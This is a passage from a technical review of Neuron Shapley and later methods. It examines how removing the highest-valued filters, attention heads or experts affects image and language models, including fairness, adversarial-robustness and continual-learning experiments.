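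### Work from 2025 and 2026

Chen, Tang and Allen (2025), in *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking*, find the top k by repeated halving. Their method, RAMPART, trains many models on small random subsets of the features and the data, ranks the features in each model, and averages the ranks. It then repeats the process with the better half of the features. With 17,216 players and k = 100, this would take eight rounds, and the last would rank about 134 candidates. RAMPART works with any measure of importance, but it trains new models, so it can't be applied directly to the filters of a network with fixed weights.

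Chen and colleagues object to using bandit algorithms to find the top k because they assume independent arms, while features are often correlated. The objection does not apply to SHAP@k's guarantee, which is based on the sum of the players' chances of error and so holds even if their samples depend on one another. But SAR relies on independent samples to set the length of its phases, so Kolpaczki and colleagues decided against combining it with shared coalitions.

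Two methods from 2026 choose coalitions adaptively but aim to estimate all the Shapley values. *ShaplEIG* is for games with resource-intensive evaluations, such as those that require retraining a model. It fits a statistical model that predicts V for unmeasured coalitions, then measures the coalition expected to be most informative about the Shapley values. With few evaluations, it was more accurate than the best existing methods, but choosing each coalition takes a lot of computation.

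*ShapleyOG* (2026) reduces this extra computation by orders of magnitude while keeping the accuracy. Choosing a coalition typically takes less than a tenth of a second. Evaluating Inception-v3 took well over a second on Ghorbani and Zou's machines, so by that measure the method would suit a network. But it has been run on games of up to 1,000 players, while Inception-v3 has 17 times as many, and the extra computation grows disproportionately with the number of players and evaluations. The results for CMCS also suggest that better estimates of all the values may not give a better top-k list.

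## What happens when the highest-valued filters are removed

Ghorbani and Zou tested their list of critical filters in Inception-v3 by removing the top filters and measuring how much worse the network performed. This test doesn't require exact Shapley values.

### The collapse of Inception-v3

Ghorbani and Zou split ImageNet's 50,000 validation images in half. They ran TMAB-Shapley on one half to find the 100 highest-valued filters, with overall accuracy as the score V. They then removed filters in order of value, starting with the highest, and measured accuracy on the other half.

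| Filters removed | Share of all filters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 74% |
| Top 10 | 0.06% | 38% |
| Top 20 | 0.12% | 8% |
| Top 30 | 0.17% | chance (about 0.1%) |
| 20 at random | 0.12% | 74% |

Removing the top 30 filters does as much damage as removing about 1,700 random ones. The last row of the table is a less demanding comparison, because a random draw of 20 filters has only about a 3% chance of including any of the top 30. That row shows that the network still works without a few typical filters, but it doesn't show that the Shapley value ranks filters better than other measures do.

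The separate test images matter because some filters get high estimates partly by luck, and removing those filters would look more damaging on the images used for the estimates than on new ones. With 25,000 new images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is at most about 0.3 percentage points, far smaller than the drops in the table.

The main run ended too early to certify its top 100 filters, but the collapse in accuracy when the first 30 are removed shows directly that those 30 are critical as a group. The test can't confirm that the other 70 are critical, because the network has no accuracy left to lose by the time they are removed.

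Removing the ten highest-valued filters cut the network's accuracy by about half. Removing the next ten lowered it to 8%, whereas another halving would have left about 19%. Although the second ten rank lower, removing them caused a larger proportional drop, probably because the first ten were already missing.

Removing a different set of 30 filters might do even more damage, because the Shapley ranking does not search for the most damaging set and can give high values to redundant filters. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper asked whether there are other ways to find critical filters, and suggested methods from feature selection. Ghorbani and Zou replied that they knew of few principled alternatives.

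A greedy search would be more direct. It would try removing each remaining filter, permanently remove the one whose loss lowers V most, and repeat. Finding 30 filters this way would take about 516,000 measurements, roughly a ninth of the 4.5 million in the main run. But it would overlook filters that back each other up, since losing either one alone has no effect, so it is not obvious which method would cause a faster collapse. Ghorbani and Zou report no such comparison.

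### Where the critical filters are

More of the top 100 filters are in the early layers than in the late ones. In the University of Washington lecture *Neuron interpretation*, Chen, Covert and Lee (2022) say it is perhaps surprising that few are in the layers closest to the classification. Ghorbani and Zou attribute this to early layers learning general features, while deeper layers learn features that matter for particular classes.

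The shape of the network probably contributes too. Inception-v3's first layer has only 32 filters, and all later layers depend on their outputs. Whatever a filter detects, removing it eliminates about 3% of the channels in the first layer but only about 0.05% in the last module, which outputs 2,048 channels.

### What the critical filters respond to

Ghorbani and Zou visualised the highest-valued filter in each of seven layers. For each filter, they collected the five validation images with the most positive activation and the five with the most negative. They also used Deep Dream, a technique that starts from a random image and repeatedly adjusts it to strengthen the filter's response. They then labelled the filters by eye, from the earliest layer to the latest: white, vertical stripes, ocean, round and crowded, crowded objects, colourful, and animal eye. In the SqueezeNet that detects gender,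 the most important filters seemed to respond to features such as background colour, skin colour, the angle of the face and the amount of hair.

Such labels are weak evidence of what a filter does. The "ocean" filter, for example, is in the fourth convolutional layer, where each output value depends on a patch of about 15 by 15 pixels of a 299 by 299 image. A filter that covers so little of the image can't detect an ocean, and more likely responds to a colour or texture common in photographs of the sea.

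Photographs also combine many features. As Chen, Covert and Lee point out, pictures of baseballs do not reveal whether a network relies on the ball's shape, colour or stitching. Synthetic images can sometimes separate such features, but they may not show how a filter responds to real photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) compares the activations that natural and synthetic images of the same class produce in each layer, and finds that the network processes the two kinds of image differently.

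The labels don't affect the ranking, which depends only on the effect of removing filters. If the "ocean" filter turned out to detect the color blue, it would be just as critical.

### Filters that a single class depends on

To find the filters that matter for one class, Ghorbani and Zou used recall as V, which is the share of the class's images that the network classifies correctly. They excluded the 20% of filters with the highest values for overall accuracy, about 3,400, so that the search would not just return filters that many classes need. They scored the filters on 25 of ImageNet's 50 validation images per class and tested the removals on the other 25.

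Neuron Shapley presents results for four classes: carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell. In each case, removing about 40 filters left the network unable to recognise the class, while its overall accuracy stayed about the same.

A filter that is critical for one class, such as zebras, could also be critical for several other animals, even though overall accuracy stays steady. Each class accounts for one image in 1,000, so losing a class completely lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, and losing ten lowers it by at most one point. Measuring recall separately on each of the other 999 classes would show whether removing the filter affects them.

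Recall also doesn't account for false alarms. A network that labelled every photograph a carousel would have perfect recall on carousels. A filter can therefore have a high value just because it makes the network more likely to answer "carousel", whatever the image shows.

Most of the class-specific filters are in the deeper layers, the opposite of the pattern for overall accuracy. The exclusion step may explain part of this difference, because it removes the early filters with the highest overall values before the search begins.

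Ghorbani and Zou visualised two critical filters for each class. One of the zebra filters seems to respond to diagonal stripes. One dumbbell filter seems to respond to the dumbbell's shape, and the other to people with visible arms. They suggest this is because arms and dumbbells often appear together in photographs. Comparing recall on pictures of dumbbells with and without people would test that interpretation.

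### Comparison with simpler rankings

Ghorbani and Zou repeated the class-specific removals, choosing filters by weight size, response size or leave-one-out score, or at random. Removing filters by Shapley value reduced recall more effectively than any of these methods. One reviewer considered the baselines rather weak because one is random and two ignore what later layers do with a filter's output.

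A filter's activation seems to be a poor guide to its importance. Dhamdhere and colleagues removed single filters from GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network, and recorded how far the score of the predicted class fell. The correlation between this fall and the filter's activation was only 0.07.

The evidence is mixed on whether large weights indicate importance. In *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (2016), accuracy dropped quickly in VGG-16, an image classification network, when the filters with the largest weights were removed. In *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026), Chen, Yin and colleagues set individual weights to zero one at a time instead of removing whole filters. At most about 25% of the largest tenth of weights were also in the tenth that affected accuracy most. Two unrelated rankings would agree on about 10%, so a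 large weight is more likely than average to be important, but most large weights are not in the most important tenth.

The relation between weight size and importance may depend on how a network is trained. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) estimated Shapley values for the neurons of small networks that classify handwritten digits. Some of the networks were trained with regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Without regularisation, weight size and Shapley value were almost uncorrelated in networks with about 50 hidden neurons, just enough for the task. The correlation was higher in larger networks. With regularisation, it was high at every network size, especially for the type of penalty that pushes many weights to zero.

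Leave-one-out is a stronger baseline because it measures a filter's actual effect on V. Its weaker result may be partly due to the small number of images. With 25 images, removing a filter can change recall only in steps of 4 percentage points. If leave-one-out used only those images, most filters probably scored exactly zero, which would make their order arbitrary. The Shapley estimate is less prone to ties because it averages a filter's effect over many damaged networks. Some of these networks are close to misclassifying an image, so even a filter with a small effect can change the result.

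A fairer test would base the leave-one-out ranking on a finer-grained score, such as the log probability of the correct class. This test would show how much of the Shapley value's advantage comes from accounting for interactions between filters.

Ancona and colleagues tested rankings by removing the least important filters first, one layer at a time, and measuring how quickly performance declined. On average, pruning by Shapley value reduced performance less than pruning at random or by weight size, activity or gradients. Shapley values are therefore useful for finding dispensable filters as well as critical ones.

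### The comparison with conductance

Conductance, the gradient-based measure, was the strongest alternative to Neuron Shapley that Ghorbani and Zou tested. When they chose filters by conductance, they had to remove 59 from Inception-v3 to reduce its accuracy to chance, about twice as many as with Neuron Shapley.

A reviewer of Ghorbani and Zou's paper called this comparison unfair because the search for high Shapley values could use 25,000 images, while the conductance ranking used only 100, fewer than one per class. Ghorbani and Zou replied that the original conductance paper had used 100 images and that these numbers gave both methods the same amount of computation. They also reran conductance with 200 images, which reduced the number of removals only from 59 to 57.

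The rerun does not fully answer the objection, because 200 images still leave out at least 800 of the 1,000 classes. The precedent is not very strong either. Dhamdhere and colleagues were checking conductance on individual predictions, and they used only 100 images because their computation scaled poorly. On average, removing 3.7 high-conductance filters was enough to change the network's prediction for an image, and only three images needed more than ten removals. Ranking filters for a whole dataset is a different task and may need many more images.

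Equal computing time is a better argument, since someone with a fixed amount of it would want to know which method uses it better. But the argument depends on how efficiently each method runs, and the same reviewer believed conductance could run much faster.

The carousel comparison avoids the problem, because both methods used 25 images to choose the filters. The table shows recall on the 25 test images.

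| Filters removed | Chosen by Shapley value | Chosen by conductance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% (5 images) | 64% (16 images) |
| 20 | 8% (2 images) | 40% (10 images) |

Each test image counts for 4 percentage points, so the standard error of a single result can be as high as 10 points. The gaps of 11 and 8 images are still unlikely to be due to chance, though they concern only one class. The reviewer had asked for conductance as a benchmark in every experiment, but the published paper gives class-specific results only for carousels.

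A removal test also suits Neuron Shapley better than conductance, because Neuron Shapley scores filters by removing them and conductance does not. The results therefore support using Neuron Shapley to find filters whose removal damages the network, but they don't show that it measures importance better in general.

Another reviewer's main reservation was the lack of comparisons with other importance measures, especially those from pruning research. The meta-review also suggested more comparison with other methods.

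### A network trained with dropout

Ghorbani and Zou also tested whether training with dropout would make a network less dependent on a few filters. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step, which makes the network less likely to rely on any one of them. It is not usually applied to the filters of standard convolutional networks. They trained a second SqueezeNet on the face photographs, giving each filter a 50% chance of being switched off. Its accuracy was 95.0%, compared with 98.0% without dropout.

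In the dropout network, the filters' values were closer to zero, and removing high-valued filters did less damage. The network also kept working after losing almost half of its filters, starting with the lowest-valued. But removing the top 30 still broke it. Those 30 are 1% of its 2,976 filters, about six times the share that broke Inception-v3.

Dropout does little to prepare a network for losing these 30 filters, because it almost never turns them all off at once. At each training step, it turns off about half of any given 30 filters, but the chance that all 30 are off together is 1 in 2 to the power 30, or about one in a billion.

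Ghorbani and Zou compared only one network of each kind. Two networks trained in the same way can differ if they start from different random weights, so dropout may not account for all of the difference.

### Tests on other networks

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the collapse in Inception-v3's accuracy. Ghorbani and Zou released their code, but finding the filters requires a lot of computation. Once the filters are identified, removing 30 of them and remeasuring accuracy is quick.

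In the closest later test, which was on a much smaller scale, Dixit and colleagues trained networks with 200 hidden neurons to classify handwritten digits, ten times for each type of training. With regularisation, removing the 40 highest-valued neurons reduced accuracy from over 90% to chance, while removing the other 160 had no effect. Without regularisation, removing the top 40 reduced accuracy only to about 50%, and removing the other 160 lowered it slightly.

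These results support the finding that a network can depend on a minority of its units, and they show that training affects how heavily it does. Regularisation concentrated importance in fewer neurons, whereas dropout seems to have spread it out in SqueezeNet. But 40 out of 200 neurons is 20%, more than 100 times the share of filters that Inception-v3 lost, so the experiment does not show as extreme a concentration. Dixit and colleagues also found that a language model collapsed after they removed its highest-valued components.

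*Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* applies the method to the filters of ResNet-18, another image network. It freezes the weights of the highest-valued filters instead of removing them, so it does not test whether the network would collapse without them.

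## Searching with other scores: bias, adversarial errors, forgetting and attention heads

An experimenter can use the same search to look for the units behind any measurable behaviour. Changing the score V changes the filters' Shapley values, but it can also make truncation and the bandit rule less reliable, because both shortcuts make assumptions about V.

### Filters that lower accuracy on a balanced set of faces

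Gender classifiers tend to be less accurate on women's faces, especially Black women's. Ghorbani and Zou trained SqueezeNet on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and looked for the filters responsible for this gap. They used accuracy on PPB as V. They describe PPB as a set of faces that represents Black women, white women, Black men and white men equally. They used half of the images to score the filters and the other half to test the effect of removing them. They focused on the filters with the most negative values, because removing those should raise accuracy.

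Algorithm 1, as printed, is not designed to find the filters with the most negative values. It concentrates its samples on filters near the 100th largest value, so it can stop sampling the most negative ones while their estimates are still rough. Running the search on −V would fix this by reversing the sign of every value, which puts the harmful filters at the top. Truncation would still have to use V. Ghorbani and Zou do not say whether they made this change.

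Removing the most negative filters raised accuracy on Black women's faces from 54.7%, barely above chance, to 81.9%. Average accuracy on PPB rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. Accuracy on white women's faces also improved substantially, and accuracy on CelebA fell slightly.

These figures suggest that accuracy may have fallen for men even though the average rose. If the four groups are equally large, a rise of 6.8 points in the average means that the changes in the four groups add up to 27.2 points. Accuracy on Black women's faces alone rose by 27.2 points, so any gain for white women must have been offset by an equal total loss for men. The removals may therefore have made the network more likely to answer "woman" for any face. Lowering the threshold for that answer could have a similar effect without any search, but Ghorbani and Zou do not report this comparison.

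Average accuracy is also an indirect measure of fairness. By additivity, a filter's value on PPB is the average of its values for the four groups. A filter with a value of −0.01 could slightly harm every group, or have a value of −0.04 for one group and zero for the others. Reporting the four values separately would distinguish these cases. An experimenter could also use the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups as V. A reviewer of Ghorbani and Zou's paper asked what the "unfair" filters respond to, but the published paper does not show them.

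Conductance, the gradient-based alternative, reached only 88.7% on PPB after removing 105 filters. Ghorbani and Zou say that Neuron Shapley removed many fewer but don't say how many. It is also unclear how many images were used for the conductance result. The published paper says half of PPB, but the reply to the NeurIPS reviewers says 100 images and adds that using 200 gave 88.5%.

Ghorbani and Zou present removing filters as a fast way to repair a network without retraining. The removal itself is fast, but finding the filters takes many measurements and a labelled, balanced set of faces. A natural baseline would be to retrain the network briefly on the same faces.

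Other methods look for biased units without Shapley values. *Debiasing Deep Chest X-Ray Classifiers using Intra- and Post-processing Methods* (2022) ranks units by a gradient-based estimate of their influence on bias. It prunes them in that order, measures bias and performance on validation images, and keeps the least biased network that still performs well enough. The method needs a differentiable measure of bias, but its minimum performance requirement is a useful safeguard. Neuron Shapley's search used accuracy on PPB as its score and set no such minimum for CelebA, so it did not control the small loss of accuracy there.

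*Fairness Pruning* (2026) runs a language model on pairs of prompts that differ only in one demographic attribute and finds the neurons whose activations change most. A second score accounts for the neurons' structural importance, and the method then sets the selected neurons to zero. A difference in activation shows only that a neuron responds to the attribute, so testing whether it makes the model's answers less fair requires removing it.

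### Filters that an attack depends on

An adversarial attack makes a network misclassify an image by altering the image so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. Ghorbani and Zou attacked Inception-v3 with projected gradient descent. This attack changes the image in 30 small steps, each of which makes a randomly chosen wrong class more likely. It changes no pixel value by more than 16/255 of the full range.

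Neuron Shapley sets V to the attack's success rate minus the accuracy on clean images. By additivity, a filter's value is what it adds to the attack's success minus what it adds to clean accuracy, so the highest values go to filters that contribute more to the attack than to clean accuracy. For example, a filter worth 0.010 to the attack and 0.004 to clean accuracy gets 0.006.

Removing the top 16 filters cut the attack's success from nearly 100% to 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. Clean accuracy fell from 74% to 67%. The modified network also recognised the true class in many of the attacked images.

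The rank correlation between these values and the filters' values for accuracy was only 0.3, and Ghorbani and Zou conclude that filters interact differently on attacked images. But the adversarial score subtracts accuracy, which lowers the correlation. If filters' contributions to the attack were unrelated to their contributions to accuracy, this subtraction would make the correlation negative, so a correlation of 0.3 suggests that the attack and ordinary classification share many filters. A direct comparison would use the attack's success rate alone as V.

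This V also causes a problem for truncation, which assumes that a low score means a failed network.

| State of Inception-v3 | Attack success | Clean accuracy | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | nearly 100% | 74% | about 0.26 |
| Top 16 filters removed | 0.1% | 67% | −0.67 |
| All filters removed | about 0.1% | about 0.1% | about 0 |

The score is lowest when the network works and the attack fails. With the paper's Inception-v3 threshold of 0.20, an order would stop once V dropped by about 0.06, when the network might still be almost intact. A threshold on clean accuracy would avoid this, but the paper does not mention a separate rule for the adversarial search.

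Conductance needed 20 filters for the same reduction in the attack's success, and clean accuracy fell to 53.2%. Part of this difference may come from the scores. Conductance cannot subtract clean accuracy directly, and Ghorbani and Zou do not say whether they used a substitute. A conductance ranking based on the attack alone would not account for which filters the network needs for clean accuracy.

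### How much protection the removals give

Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that the modified network is still vulnerable to a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the network's weights and designs new images against it. Two reviewers asked whether the test had reused images made for the original network. One pointed out that this would make the result much less surprising, since such images exploit the details of one particular network. The paper also doesn't test removing 16 other filters of similar importance, which would show how much of the drop depends on the choice of filters.

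The released code makes the attack images before each removal order and does not update them as it removes filters. From the second order onwards, it makes them before restoring the filters removed in the previous order, so the attack targets a badly damaged network. The images may not fool the intact network. The code also uses the attack's success alone as V, without subtracting clean accuracy. The code may therefore differ from the version used for the published results.

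Ghorbani and Zou also tested images made to fool networks with other architectures. The paper describes these as black-box attacks, in which the attacker does not know the network's weights. The attacks' success rate fell by 37% on average, but the paper does not give the starting rates or say whether the drop is relative or in percentage points.

One NeurIPS reviewer of Ghorbani and Zou's paper called that description potentially misleading. A black-box attacker can normally submit images to the network and see its predictions, and many attacks use those predictions to improve the image step by step. The experiment did not appear to include any attacks of this kind. Another reviewer wrote that robustness against one specific attack is "practically useless". Ghorbani and Zou replied that many real attackers have only black-box access, so pruning can still be an effective repair. That argument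 needs a test against attackers who can query the modified network.

The result is therefore good evidence that these attack images depend on a few filters, but weak evidence of a defence. The approach is better suited to removing a backdoor, as Guan and colleagues did with ShapPruning, because the attacker has already built the backdoor into the weights and cannot adapt it afterwards.

### Filters to freeze between tasks

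A high value can also mark a filter for protection. When a network learns several tasks in sequence, training on a new task changes weights that earlier tasks relied on, and accuracy on those tasks can collapse, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, by Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang, runs the search on ResNet-18 after each task, with performance on that task as V. It then freezes the weights of the highest-valued filters and trains the rest on the next task. Later tasks can still use the frozen filters' output.

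For ImageNet, each task gets 20% of the filters. Ten tasks would need twice as many filters as the network has, so some filters have to be shared. Some filters keep high values across all tasks, while values in the later layers vary more from one task to the next.

The method decides which filters still need samples using a confidence interval with half-width z × σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a filter's contributions, n is the number of samples and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For a filter with a standard deviation of one percentage point and 100 samples, the half-width is 0.002. The Bernstein interval used by Ghorbani and Zou would give 0.09, about 46 times as much, and nearly all of that comes from its range term. The narrower interval makes the search far faster. But without a range term, the search needs a minimum number of samples to avoid dropping a critical filter too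 early, and the printed algorithm does not set one.

On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images, the search's forward passes take only 54 seconds per task. Classifying a single image takes 0.4 milliseconds on the same hardware, so the search can make at most 135,000 measurements, enough to go through all 4,800 of ResNet-18's filters in about 28 different orders. Truncation allows more orders, but the ranking must still be rough.

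Vahedifar and colleagues report the following average accuracy on ImageNet over all classes at the end of training. The network is not told which task an image comes from. NFL+, an earlier method by two of the same researchers, is the strongest alternative that stores no old images.

| Number of tasks | Shapley freezing | NFL+ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41.3% | 38.4% |
| 20 | 34.2% | 31.5% |
| 50 | 25.6% | 22.4% |

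The 10-task result is inconsistent with other numbers in the paper. The table of computing requirements gives 39.4% for the same setting, and the final accuracies on the ten separate tasks also average 39.4%. At 39.4%, the lead over NFL+ would fall from 2.9 points to 1.0, which is small compared with NFL+'s standard deviation of 3.9 points between runs.

The claim of almost no forgetting has a similar problem. The paper reports a backward transfer of −0.05, which is the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks after the network has learned later ones. But accuracy on the first ImageNet task falls from 78.0% to 21.2%, and the average loss over the first nine tasks is 32 points, compared with 38 for NFL+. Freezing therefore seems to reduce forgetting somewhat in this setting but not prevent it. Forgetting is zero only in an easier version where the network is told which task each image belongs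 to and can use that task's own filters.

### Does the ranking or the freezing help?

Vahedifar and colleagues found that performance collapsed without the mask that freezes filters, and dropped sharply when even 1% of the frozen weights could change. These tests show that freezing matters. To test whether the Shapley ranking also matters, the paper would need to compare it with freezing the same number of filters chosen at random or by weight size, but it reports no such comparison.

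Its main ablation changes only how the values are estimated. On CIFAR-100, plain Monte Carlo sampling gives a final accuracy of 54.92% in a 97-minute run, adding truncation gives 54.84% in 73 minutes, and adding the bandit rule gives 54.70% in 62 minutes. As these shortcuts are added, the variation in the filters' scores between runs more than doubles. Vahedifar and colleagues conclude that the shortcuts preserve the ranking, but the same numbers would also appear if the exact ranking made little difference.

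A comparison with Winning SubNetworks (WSN), which also freezes part of the network for each task, comes closest to testing the ranking. When both methods are given the task identity and can use half of the network per task, Shapley freezing reaches 79.8% on CIFAR-100 and WSN reaches 64.0%. Vahedifar and colleagues say that this isolates the contribution of the Shapley ranking, but the methods also differ in that WSN selects individual weights rather than whole filters.

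### Attention heads in a multilingual model

The search can use fewer players if it scores the attention heads of a language model. Most language models are transformers, whose layers contain these heads, and each head lets the model combine information from different positions in a text. Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, scored the 144 heads of XLM-R Base, a model trained on many languages, to find those that help with some languages and interfere with others. They fine-tuned the model on English data only, then used its accuracy on 512 examples in each target language as V.

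They remove a head by multiplying its output by zero. They stop each order once half of the heads are removed, whatever the accuracy, so they don't have to choose a threshold for every dataset. Their bandit rule is meant to find harmful heads, so it stops sampling a head once the lower end of its Bernstein interval is above zero, when the head is unlikely to be harmful. Unlike Neuron Shapley's rule, it doesn't estimate the k-th largest value, so it avoids the many extra samples needed for filters near that value.

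The cautious intervals are usable here because there are only 144 players. On the English version of XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the model is 84.1% accurate and guessing gives 33.3%. The heads therefore share about 51 percentage points, or 0.35 each on average. With Held and Yang's settings, the range term is 10.2 divided by the number of samples, so an average head needs at least 2,900 samples before its interval can exclude zero. An average Inception-v3 filter would need about 240,000. Each order takes about 72 measurements for the heads and 1,700 for the filters, so the totals are roughly 200,000 measurements for the heads and 400 million for the filters.

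The search was still slow, taking Held and Yang several days on one graphics processor. They estimated that it took about 100 times as much computation as a gradient-based ranking. But the results were stable across three separate runs, which all identified the same negative heads for removal.

Removing between four and nine heads improved accuracy on XNLI in all 15 languages, by 1.59 points on average. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads usually lowered it. Removing heads according to a gradient-based ranking mostly left accuracy about the same, which Held and Yang attribute to the ranking using the gradient's size but not its sign. Such a ranking can find heads with little effect, but it does not separate harmful heads from useful ones.

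On a second task, labelling parts of speech, scores improved for six of 13 languages, and the other seven had no negative heads to remove. Chinese improved the most, from 50.2% to 62.6% with 18 heads removed. Removing 18 random heads also raised the Chinese score, to 55.3%, so about five of the 12 percentage points did not depend on the Shapley ranking.

Changing only the language of the test examples reversed one head's value. The fifth head in layer six had a positive value for Swahili and a strongly negative one for the other 14 languages. In one Swahili example, it connected the endings of two forms of the verb "to live". But in 56% of Swahili inputs, all words attended mainly to the markers between sentences, compared with 41% in other languages. Held and Yang treat that as a sign that a head's function does not apply to the input. They suggest this head captures a pattern that is rare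 even in Swahili and adds noise elsewhere.

How well English values worked for other languages also depended on the task. On XNLI, heads with negative values in English were mostly harmful in other languages too, so removing them improved accuracy almost as much as removing heads chosen separately for each language. For part-of-speech tagging, every head had a positive value in English, so the English values identified no heads to remove, even though removing heads helped in six other languages.

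Held and Yang also compared the bandit method with plain Monte Carlo sampling by removing heads step by step. Averaged over all stages, XNLI accuracy with the bandit ranking was 1.6 points higher than with the Monte Carlo ranking, but only 0.6 points higher than with the gradient ranking. The gradient ranking did better than the bandit ranking once more than 80% of the heads were gone, but by then accuracy was not much better than chance with either.

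### Experts in larger language models

In 2025, Dixit and colleagues applied sampled Shapley values to Mixtral 8x7B, a much larger language model with tens of billions of parameters. Each of its 32 layers has eight blocks called experts, and a router chooses which of them process each piece of text. The 256 experts are the players. The researchers measured V on arithmetic, identifying a language and naming capital cities.

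In the first six layers, the experts' values were highly correlated across all tasks. In the later layers, they were similar for tasks of the same kind but differed sharply between kinds. For example, arithmetic relied heavily on the middle layers, while factual questions relied on the first and last. Changing the kind of task that defines V therefore changes which later experts the search finds, but many of the early ones stay the same.

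The values for simple arithmetic also predicted which experts mattered for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which the model was about 65% accurate. Removing the 70 lowest-valued experts reduced accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-valued expert. Removing the 40 highest-valued experts reduced accuracy to zero. Removing only the lowest-valued expert raised accuracy slightly, perhaps because the router sometimes chose it when another expert would have done better.

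Two methods from 2026 reduce the computation by replacing performance with something easier to measure. *SHAPE* (Zhang, 2026) scores experts in models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B without removing any of them. It defines the worth of a set of experts as the number of times the router chooses exactly that set. It estimates the worth of the set without one expert from how many of the observed sets contain the remaining members, and scales this estimate down so that no contribution is negative. The scores are not meant to be exact Shapley values. Accuracy stayed competitive when the method was used to remove 20% or 40% of the experts. But the scores measure how the router uses an expert rather than whether the expert helps, so they could not identify a harmful expert like the one in Mixtral.

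*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) scores attention heads in GPT-2, BERT-base and TinyLlama by entropy, a measure of how varied their attention patterns are. The joint term for a pair of heads is the pair's entropy minus the two separate entropies, so it is negative when their patterns overlap. Each head's score is its own entropy plus half the joint term for every pair it belongs to, so the score ignores interactions among three or more heads. A head scores highly if its pattern varies a lot and differs from those of the other heads, whether or not the model needs it for a task.

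## What the collapse shows about concentrated importance

Inception-v3 fails when it loses 30 of its 17,216 filters. This shows that the network depends on those filters to recognise images, but not that the ability is located in them.

### Necessary, sufficient and dispensable

Three claims about a small set K of units are easy to confuse:

- **K is necessary.** The network fails without the units in K, even if all the others work.
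- **K is sufficient.** The network works with the units in K alone, so V(K) is close to the full score.
- **The rest are dispensable.** The network keeps working after losing units outside K.

If K is sufficient, the network can lose all its other units at once and still work. A network that tolerates the loss of any 20 ordinary units may still fail after losing 2,000 of them, in which case K is not sufficient.

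The collapse of Inception-v3 shows that the top 30 filters are necessary. Ghorbani and Zou did not test the network with only those 30, but it would almost certainly fail, because removing a random 10% of its filters is enough to break it. A random 10% includes only three of the top 30 on average, and the network keeps 38% accuracy without its top ten, so most of the damage from random removal probably comes from filters outside the top 30. Removing random filters while keeping the top 30 would test this directly.

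### Random removals from earlier networks

Two years before Neuron Shapley, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how a network's accuracy falls as they removed more randomly chosen units. They set each removed unit's output to zero and averaged the results over ten random removal orders. They tested a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet.

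Networks trained on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on correct labels. Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks of the same design on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images. The five that did best on new images withstood random removals better than the five that did worst. How much a network depends on its typical units therefore varies with what it has learned, even when the design stays the same.

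These experiments provide little evidence about whether a network has a small critical set, because random draws of a few units usually miss it, as they did in Inception-v3.

Morcos and colleagues suggest that dropout may not protect a network from targeted removal. A network can survive dropout by copying information into several units, but it needs only enough copies to withstand the share of units that dropout switches off. Removing every copy at once would still destroy the information. This could explain why the SqueezeNet trained with dropout still failed without its top 30 filters.

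They also asked whether the units that matter most are those that respond to one particular class. Their selectivity score compares a unit's average activity for its favourite class with its average activity for all other classes:

selectivity = (favourite − others) / (favourite + others)

A unit that is three times as active for dogs as for everything else has a selectivity score of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. In the digit network, this score had almost no correlation (0.095) with the damage from removing the unit. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even be harmful.

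That conclusion goes beyond what the experiment shows. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that removing a unit from a trained network cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective units.

### Units that one class depends on

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) argued that overall accuracy hides what selective units do. They removed single units from the image networks AlexNet and ResNet-18 and measured accuracy for each class. One unit in an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of places responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. If these are percentage points, those two classes account for about half of the overall drop, since (23 + 15)/365 is 0.10 points.

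Removing a single unit from AlexNet's last convolutional layer lowered accuracy on some class by over 10% for more than half of the units. The largest change across 365 classes will be fairly big by chance alone, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random combinations of units for comparison. The worst-affected class then lost less accuracy, which suggests that individual units specialise.

They also removed units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered that accuracy by about 28% on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%, while removing random units had a negligible effect. This greedy search, which Ghorbani and Zou did not try on Inception-v3, covered only a single layer and one class at a time.

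Dropout changed where the specialised units were. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to the last convolutional layer, removing a single unit from that layer did much less damage to any one class, but removing one from the layer before it did more. Testing only one layer can therefore make a network look less dependent on individual units when the dependence has partly moved to another layer.

All these experiments test whether units are necessary. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, also tested whether a few units are sufficient. They ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16, trained on the same 365 kinds of places, by how much removing each one alone lowered accuracy on a class. They ranked the units on training images and tested the removals on other images. The table shows the results for ski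 resorts. Class accuracy is measured on a balanced test of telling ski resorts from other places, so guessing gives 50%.

| Units removed from the layer | Ski resort accuracy | Accuracy over all classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

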